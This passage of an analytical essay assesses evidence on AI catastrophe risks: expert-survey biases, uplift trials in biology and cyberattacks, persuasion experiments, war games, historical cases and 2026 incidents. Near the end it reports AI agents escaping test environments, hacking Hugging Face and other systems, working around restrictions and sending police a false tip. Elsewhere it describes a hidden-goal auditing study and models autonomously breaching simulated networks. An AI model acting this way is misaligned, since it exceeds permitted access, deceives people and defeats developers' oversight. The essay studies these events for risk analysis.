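Exaggeration can change a ranking only if it is greater for some risks than for others. If worried experts doubled all 24 probabilities, the order would stay the same, but it could change if, say, people who study power centralisation were more alarmed about their subject than people who study discrimination. The Delphi study is exposed to this problem because people rated their own specialities, and some may well have chosen a speciality because it seemed especially dangerous.

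#### The effect of the answer format

A survey's answer options can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people who divide probability among categories lean towards giving each an equal share. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20%, close to the highest estimated chances of catastrophe in the Delphi study, 21.5% and 21%.

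The experts didn't simply divide their points equally, or every risk would have scored 20%. But even leaning towards an equal split would raise the estimate for a very unlikely catastrophe, such as one from toxic content, far more than the estimate for a likely one. That would bring the estimates for the 24 risks closer together and help explain why none fell below 5%. Researchers could test this by giving some experts a scale with more levels below "catastrophic" and checking whether they gave catastrophe a lower probability.

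Averages may also hide deep disagreement. An average of 5% among the hundred discrimination experts could mean that all said 5%, or that ninety said zero and ten said 50%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed sharply over how many points to give catastrophe, especially for dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI pursuing its own goals. The study used averages for severity and didn't require consensus.

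Seeing other people's answers can correct misunderstandings, which is one purpose of a Delphi study. It can also draw people towards the group's average even when they have learned nothing new. In later rounds, the survey filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave a poor first guess unchanged.

#### Little chance to learn from mistakes

People who estimate the chance of a global catastrophe get almost no feedback on their accuracy, whereas weather forecasters can check hundreds of forecasts to learn whether it rains on 30% of the days when they say 30%. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the second by a factor of only 1.1.

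Superforecasters have the same difficulty. They earned their reputation on questions that were resolved quickly, and that skill may not carry over to events that have never happened. Experts get better feedback on risks that already cause measurable losses, such as cybercrime, so their estimates for ordinary cyberattacks deserve more confidence than their estimates for AI pursuing its own goals.

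Before a catastrophe happens, the best evidence available is about individual steps that could lead to one, such as whether a model can break out of a test environment. Some evidence of this kind has appeared since the Delphi experts gave their last ratings in November 2025. One of them had written that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Experts who had seen that might have ranked loss of control differently.

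## What experiments show about single steps

Researchers can test single steps of a pathway that might lead to a catastrophe, though they can't run an experiment on the catastrophe itself. In a typical trial, they randomly assign some people to use an AI model and others to use only ordinary tools, then compare how far the two groups get. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, the comparison directly estimates the marginal risk at that step. To test what a model can do without human help, researchers put it in a simulated setting and count its successes.

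An analyst still has to combine the result for one step with the chances of success at the other steps. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI triples the chance of one step, the total rises to 3 in 10,000. Even if AI makes that step certain, the total only rises to 1 in 1,000, because the other three steps each still have a 10% chance.

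### Biological weapons

Worries about AI and biology grew when models began to beat specialists on written tests. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But laboratory work also takes manual skill, which a written test can't measure.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It gave 77 the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the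 production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

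More sensitive measures slightly favoured AI. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the stage. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest effect on beginners but makes a very large one unlikely.

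AI helps beginners a great deal with tasks they can do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and coding problems and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16×" is a ratio of odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times. In the laboratory, however, the models often made mistakes that beginners were poorly placed to spot, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A ranking based on written tests would overstate how much these models helped untrained people.

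Trained people may gain more, since they can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a planning exercise in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no comparable trial of experts doing the laboratory work.

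The Active Site trial also left out much of the pathway. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and they did not have to avoid detection or cause an outbreak. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case, partly because both models and their users are improving. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

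The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The predicted increase in risk is much smaller than the laboratory benefit, perhaps because the forecasters expected other steps to stop most attackers, or most such outbreaks to have nothing to do with AI.

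The trial is a reason to lower the ranking's risk estimate for untrained attackers using models from mid-2025. It gives little information about how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state laboratory, since both start with far more skill.

### Cyberattacks

An experiment can cover more of a cyberattack, because nearly all of it takes place on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model has to navigate the network on its own, combine many steps and recover from its mistakes.

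| Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
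| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. An attack on it requires 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that they would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 on average. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded twice as often, but each version had only ten attempts, so the improvement could be luck.

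Zero Energy is much harder. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with a security firm and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved it in 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

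If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so luck is unlikely to explain these results. Both Astra models also formed and tested their own hypotheses and built tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

The test conditions matter for what follows from this. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main ones:

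- The institute switched off the safeguards that limit the public version's help with hacking.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching it or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. They still had no passwords or other login details.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

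Because of the setup error, the test is better evidence that a model can move through a network than that it can get in from outside. It also doesn't show whether a model could stay hidden from a security team. The missing safeguards matter more for attacks by ordinary customers than for cases where someone steals the model or its developer loses control of it. But the test can't show whether a model would attack without instructions, because the institute told these models to attack.

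The institute also did not compare the models with human hackers. Skilled people can already break into well-defended networks, so the result measures what the models can do, not how much risk they add. Much of the added risk may come from a larger number of attacks. At $168 each, 600 attempts would cost about $100,000. By SaferAI's formula, cheap attempts could raise expected harm even if AI were no better than a good human hacker.

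Breaking into one company is also far from a catastrophe. To cause one, an attacker would have to do enormous damage through many companies at once, or reach the systems that run equipment such as power stations. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial network with such systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, but the later version completed the simulation three times in ten. No test of an attacker alone can show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

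Even so, evidence on this step has changed faster than on any other. The Delphi experts gave their final ratings about five months before any model had finished even The Last Ones, so their estimates for weapons and cyberattacks are now partly based on outdated assumptions about how much skill an attacker needs.

### Political persuasion

Manipulation lies on an indirect pathway, and the first step of that pathway is easy to test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

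Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the conditions they tested, models moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

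Tailoring arguments to the individual, the technique many people fear most, added less than one point. Telling models to give plenty of facts and evidence worked better, but it also made them less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The falsehoods themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up than when they told it to use facts. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, true or false, and a model that produces many claims quickly may get more of them wrong.

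Extra training also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Large AI companies may therefore have little advantage over smaller groups in influencing voters, which weakens one link between manipulation and the concentration of power.

A more recent paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), used tougher comparisons. It compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, four of them world champions, and found that AI did better than the experts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions without revealing that this was their purpose. The paper found that AI could influence actions as well as attitudes.

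#### Persuasion in everyday use

These experiments assume that the conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three American states first used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

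The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure that compares the change with how widely people's opinions differ. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034, about a tenth as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the two effects would have been about 21 percentage points and 1 point, though the second estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

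Hidden persuasion mostly failed because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who did receive a hidden argument was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Participants also became somewhat more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that argued more forcefully might lose customers.

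The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also studied only one issue, though they expected opinions on it to be easy to change.

#### From an opinion to an election, and beyond

Suppose that 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot a month before an election, that it moves 10% of them to another candidate, and that 40% of the effect lasts until they vote. Then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.2%, of the vote changes. That could decide a very close election, but most elections aren't that close. If the other side has an equally persuasive chatbot, the two effects might cancel out.

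Changing who wins an election is also different from destroying democracy, because a party that wins a fair vote with a chatbot's help can still lose the next one. For democracy to break down, somebody has to cancel elections or ignore their results, and courts, officials and soldiers have to let them. None of the experiments tested those steps.

These experiments also can't show whether AI would make people believe more or fewer falsehoods over many years. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. A chatbot that can talk someone out of a false belief about vaccines could help in a pandemic, so AI's persuasive ability may raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on who uses it.

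Persuasion experiments are therefore strong evidence for the first step of this pathway but weak evidence for the whole pathway. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is a reason to rank hidden manipulation by chatbots lower than earlier results suggested. It is less relevant to false news, faked recordings or campaigns by people who openly try to persuade.

### Military decisions

Armed forces could use AI models for advice in a crisis. If the models tend to recommend force, they might help turn a dispute into a war between nuclear powers. Researchers have tested for this tendency in war games where models play national leaders or advise them.

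In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing, although some reduced the level of violence. No human teams played the same games, so the result doesn't show that models are more dangerous than people.

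In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the experts' teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but they could be more aggressive and varied with the model and its instructions. The models also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which suggests they were poor substitutes for real teams.

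In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five older models each run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few cases they launched nuclear weapons. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) repeated the design with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. A model's tendency to escalate may therefore depend largely on how people set it up.

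The main objection to these studies is that behavior in a simulation is weak evidence of behavior in real command. Nobody dies in a war game, and its designer chooses the scenario and the available moves. A model may also respond as if the scenario were fiction, since its training data includes many stories about war. Real leaders have advisers, fear for their families and can wait for more information.

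This objection is somewhat weaker for models than for human players. In a real crisis, a model would also receive text and data and would have no family to fear for, so the simulation may be closer to its real task. But the pathway to war depends just as much on whether the people in charge follow the model's advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied that next step by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to trust it too much. The participants were ordinary people making low-stakes choices, so trained officers might behave differently. A more useful experiment would compare how often officers with and without AI advice escalate in a war game.

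For now, war games give governments a good reason to test any model before letting it advise commanders, but they don't provide a probability to use in a ranking.

### What is easy to test

Experiments are easier to run on problems with short steps and clear results. The AI Security Institute can repeat a cyberattack for $168 and know within a day or two whether it worked. Velez and colleagues needed three months and more than 3,000 people to measure the effect of hidden persuasion on a single opinion.

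Concentration of power is far harder to test. Nobody can randomly assign some countries to replace their soldiers with AI and others to keep them, then wait fifty years to see which remain democracies. Even if governments agreed, the sample would be only about 200 countries, and what one does affects the others. Gradual disempowerment is hard to test for the same reasons.

Funding can widen the gap in evidence between problems. The Active Site trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group created by AI companies that already treat biological weapons as a priority. Experiments on a problem produce numbers, which make it easier to justify more experiments on it.

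The lack of a positive result should count against a pathway only to the extent that experiments could have produced one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubled the odds of success in the Active Site trial and a 50% chance that it made no difference. The trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling, and about a 95% chance of finding no significant effect if AI made no difference. After the trial found no significant effect, that person's estimate of the chance of a doubling should fall from 50% to about 40%. Without the trial, it would have stayed at 50%. The absence of experiments on the concentration of power is therefore no reason to rank it lower.

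The fact that nobody can test a problem is no reason to rank it higher either. Experiments can show that a fear was exaggerated, as the study of hidden persuasion did, but they can't do this for a problem that nobody can test.

A problem can also be easy to test but only weakly connected to catastrophe. A researcher can give a hiring model the same job application under different names and measure discrimination in an afternoon. The result may be excellent evidence of unfair treatment, but it would still be just as hard to test whether that treatment would weaken a country's response to a pandemic.

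Researchers can sometimes test a single step in a long pathway. One route to an AI-enabled coup depends on systems that are secretly loyal to a small group, so it matters whether inspectors could detect them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, failed. Similar tests could show which inspections would detect a disloyal military system, but not how long a regime would last after a coup that inspections failed to prevent.

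## What the record of real harm shows

Researchers have used historical cases to measure parts of the link between hate propaganda and mass killing, and of the link between job losses and extremists coming to power. Neither link can be tested by experiment. Most of the measured cases involve technologies older than general-purpose AI, so they are an imperfect guide, but unlike forecasts, they have known outcomes.

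### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

From April to July 1994, extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised the killing of the country's Tutsi minority. Between 500,000 and a million people died. By death toll alone, the genocide is at or just below the threshold Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophe, and far above the thresholds used by California and OpenAI.

Throughout the Rwandan genocide, the radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged the Hutu majority to attack them and made clear that the government would not punish anyone who did. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans, and RTLM was the most popular station. Comparing regions that could hear the station with regions that couldn't could mislead about its effect, because its founders may have put their transmitters where people were already inclined to violence.

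*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to get around this problem. A hill between a transmitter and a village blocks the signal, so one village may receive a station that its neighbour can't. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same small district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on where the hills happened to be, which is close to random assignment. He measured violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

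Villages with better reception had more violence. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12–13% more participation in the violence. Reception of another station, which did not broadcast calls for genocide, had no such effect. The table gives rounded estimates for the whole country.

| Kind of violence | People prosecuted | Share attributed to RTLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
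| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 29% | 22,000 |
| Individuals outside those groups | 433,000 | 6.5% | 28,000 |
| All | 510,000 | 9.9% | 51,000 |

Most of the effect on militias came from reception in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this was because the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then went from village to village recruiting others. The broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to primary school.

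RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative. The estimate also holds only if the organisers would not have replaced the station had someone shut it down.

Even if the estimate is right, hundreds of thousands of people would have died without the broadcasts. Ord's formula for a risk factor counts only the change in the probability of a catastrophe, so it would assign RTLM almost nothing, whereas expected harm would include the 50,000 deaths. Rankings should therefore account for how much worse false information could make a catastrophe already under way, as well as whether it could set one off.

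#### Later criticism

Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, based on earlier research, gives radio a smaller role in the genocide. Straus estimated where the station could be heard and compared this with the dates on which killing began. In many places beyond its likely range, the violence started as early as anywhere. The tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten cases in which attacks followed the broadcast of a name or place, and Straus notes that even 200 such cases would be a small fraction of the attacks. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real impact". The two researchers also disagree about the stronger transmitter's location. Yanagizawa-Drott places it on a mountain in the north-west, while the court testimony that Straus used places it in the capital.

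Gordon Danning objects in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* that reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered to listen where the signal was good and many farmed on high slopes. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also found that leaving reception out of the statistical model hardly changed how well it predicted violence.

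The point about listening is a serious one, but the prediction test is weaker than it looks. A cause responsible for a tenth of the violence can easily add little to a prediction that already uses many other facts about each village. Differences between districts alone account for 72% of the variation in radio coverage, so a model that includes the districts already contains most of that information. (FIRE, which published Danning's summary, is a group that campaigns for free speech.)

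The newest study is harder to dismiss. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they describe as more accurate measures of both coverage and participation. They found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part, but killing was more likely to start immediately in places with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped to assemble the first group of attackers.

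The figure of 10% is therefore disputed, and may well be too high. Researchers agree more widely that the radio helped people who already meant to kill, by bringing in local leaders or getting attacks started sooner. Those people had the support of a government and militias during a civil war. False information is most dangerous under such conditions, so a ranking that assumes it is equally dangerous everywhere will overrate it in most countries and underrate it in a few.

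### Facebook in Myanmar

The case of Facebook in Myanmar is closer to AI because the company uses machine learning to choose what people see, though those systems do a single job, unlike general-purpose models.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army attacked hundreds of villages of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, after an armed Rohingya group had killed 12 members of the security forces. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. Nearly 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year, and at least 392 villages were partly or wholly destroyed. The mission called for senior officers to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide.

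Its conclusions about Facebook were more cautious than many later retellings. It called the site "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response slow and ineffective. It asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to real attacks, but did not conclude that Facebook had caused the violence. It also regretted that the company could not provide figures for hate speech in Myanmar.

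*Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign* (Koumjian, 2024), a statement for the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar, has since described a covert network through which the military systematically spread hatred of the Rohingya during the attacks. Investigators analysed 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017, with a potential audience of millions, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). This is strong evidence of intent, but it does not show how many people behaved differently because of what they read.

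*When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024) tries to measure that effect much as the Rwandan study did, using mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. It finds no link between access and ethnic conflict across the country as a whole. The exception is the Rohingya crisis, where it finds some evidence that conflict was slightly more likely in places with access.

This method probably suits Myanmar less well than Rwanda. Soldiers did most of the killing, and the army had flown two of the divisions involved into the region shortly beforehand. Researchers can learn little from phone coverage in a Rohingya village about what those soldiers had read, or about whether propaganda had made the wider public more willing to tolerate the attacks. They could therefore find a weak link between local coverage and violence whether propaganda had a large national effect or none.

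The University of California's conflict research institute, IGCC, found that Facebook users in Myanmar were less intolerant than people who were offline. That makes it harder to argue that Facebook simply made its users hateful. But the comparison can't show how the site affected them, because people who could afford a smartphone may already have differed from their neighbours.

The attacks' 10,000 deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold of thousands if AI had caused them, but not the Delphi study's threshold of a million. The state was the main perpetrator in Myanmar, as in Rwanda. The mission cited a troop build-up weeks before the attacks and decades of official discrimination. Generative AI could have written the army's posts more cheaply, but the army does not seem to have been short of propaganda.

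### Lost jobs and extremist votes

For job loss, researchers have good evidence on one early step, from economic trouble to support for extreme parties. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. People whose work was more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

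According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, someone more exposed than three-quarters of the sample was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone less exposed than three-quarters of it. That gap is large relative to such parties' average support of about 5%. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy.

Financial crises have had a similar effect. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) examined over 100 crises and more than 800 elections in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties' votes rose by about a third on average, for example from 6% to 8%. Street protests more than doubled, and parliaments became more divided. Most of these effects had faded after ten years.

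Neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps without a banking crisis had effects this large. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a financial crisis as an inexcusable failure and resent bank bailouts. If this explanation is right, the collapse in AI investment that some economists fear might be more politically dangerous than gradual job losses, provided it brought down banks as well as technology companies.

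A rise in far-right votes is far from a catastrophe. Austria's Freedom Party joined governments in 2000 and 2017, and free elections continued after it left office both times. For job loss to lead to mass death through this route, an extreme party has to win power, remove the limits on that power and then start a war or a campaign of killing. Neither study measures any of those steps.

However, an average can hide the most harmful case. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after a slump and a banking collapse. The war its leaders began killed tens of millions of people. One crisis among more than a hundred may account for nearly all the deaths that followed from any of them, so the typical outcome, a few extra seats that disappear within ten years, is a poor guide to the expected harm. Many other factors contributed to Hitler's rise, including a lost war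 and a weak constitution, so the German case shows that economic trouble can help lead to catastrophe, but not how often it is enough to do so.

AI may also push voters towards income redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in Denmark, India, the UK and the US, found that in some groups those who expected AI to replace them were more in favour of it. That could lead to better support for the unemployed. But the survey only shows a link between two opinions, and workers who have actually lost their jobs may react differently.

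All of this evidence comes from economies that still needed most people's work. It is relevant to ordinary unemployment, but barely relevant to the gradual disempowerment that might follow if AI replaced nearly all workers.

### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which a deployed AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The Partnership on AI opened it to the public in 2020, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. The editors don't have to establish that the AI was at fault.

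MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports, sort each incident by the same domains as the AI Risk Repository, and grade how severe the harm was. Readers can then separate privacy violations from fraud, or reputational damage from deaths. The grades depend on what journalists wrote, so the model may overrate harm that was reported dramatically or miss severe harm that was reported blandly.

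Stanford University's AI Index, an annual review of the field, counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI became more dangerous to use. If AI use had doubled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by more than a fifth. Reporters may also have become more interested in such incidents, and nobody knows how many never reached the press.

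Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be noticed than others. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, and a crash involving a self-driving car leaves a police report, but a job applicant rejected by a biased program usually doesn't know about the bias. Incident counts therefore tend to understate discrimination compared with fakes and accidents. They can't capture slow changes such as the concentration of power at all, because no single event makes the news.

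Severity varies even more. One entry may concern an embarrassing chatbot reply and the next a system that harmed thousands of families, yet each counts as one incident. Counting incidents by type shows which problems are often reported, but it is not evidence that the most common type is the closest to catastrophe.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The database records one of the most serious cases of algorithmic discrimination as a single incident. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It could demand a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their homes, and many parents lost their jobs or their health.

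From 2013 the authority used a program that learned from past cases to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. In *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International (2021) found that the program treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the program gave no reasons for the scores. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

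By ordinary standards this was a national disaster, but it falls below most thresholds for a catastrophe. The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and has recognised more than 30,000 parents, which comes to at least €900 million. Even a final bill of €10 billion would be only about a tenth of the Delphi study's financial threshold. The total could exceed the $1 billion threshold in California's law, but the law counts only single incidents of the kinds it lists, and fifteen years of wrongful fraud accusations don't qualify.

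It is also hard to say how much harm AI added. The program was built for one purpose and would not count as general-purpose AI. A strict law and the authority's own practice turned small errors into ruinous debts, and human investigators had picked out many of the families without the program. Software probably made the discrimination more systematic and harder to challenge, but even with a fairer program, the same office would still have put some parents into debt over a missing signature.

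The scandal is also a small test of the usual argument for linking discrimination to catastrophe, which is that unfair decisions destroy trust and leave a country less able to cope with a crisis. The Dutch government fell in the middle of the COVID-19 pandemic. Two months later the country held a normal election, and the outgoing prime minister's party came first. Trust may have suffered in ways an election result can't show, particularly among the families and communities that the authority had targeted. Still, the state kept functioning despite a severe national injustice. The same injustice could do more political damage in a country without the Netherlands' wealth, strong courts and free press.

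### Electricity

Environmental burden is the easiest of the seven problems to measure. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable. The agency's figure for 2025 was about 485 terawatt-hours, according to Enlit World. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase, or roughly 385 terawatt-hours.

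The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so AI's part of the increase equals a little over 1% of today's supply. If all of it came from power stations with average emissions, about 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would add about 170 million tonnes a year, or slightly less than 0.5% of the world's energy-related emissions. That is as much as some countries emit. It is a real burden, and someone ranking problems by measurable damage might reasonably place it high. But it changes the chance of a climate catastrophe only as much as the same emissions from any other source would.

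The electricity grid could also link AI-related social problems to catastrophic risk. The agency warned that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support. Texas's grid failed in February 2021, when a winter storm froze gas equipment and power stations. Millions of people lost heat and light, and the state counted 246 deaths. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion, a range that includes the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold.

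Data centres did not cause that failure. AI could cause a similar one only if new data centres used up the spare capacity a grid needs in an emergency and a severe storm arrived before anyone built more capacity. This pathway to a regional financial catastrophe is short and quite plausible. It is also relatively easy to interrupt, because an operator can disconnect data centres before homes. A 2025 Texas law requires new large users to accept this. The shortage of grid connections and equipment that the agency describes will also delay some of the projected data centres.

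The amount of electricity AI uses is weak evidence on whether that use could lead to catastrophe. Someone who believes it could has to say whether the catastrophe would come through the climate, the grid or something else, and then argue for each step from energy use to that outcome.

### Direct pathways in 2026

Until recently, most examples of AI systems acting outside their developers' control came from experiments. In 2026, developers began to report real cases.

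On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction rather than stopping. In one case, which Fortune also reported, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

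Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. One of these incidents was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

One step on the pathway to loss of control is a model leaving the limits people set for it and interfering with systems it has no permission to touch. These events are examples of it, so the estimate for that step should rise. Most analysts presumably thought it quite likely already, so their estimates for the whole pathway should rise only modestly.

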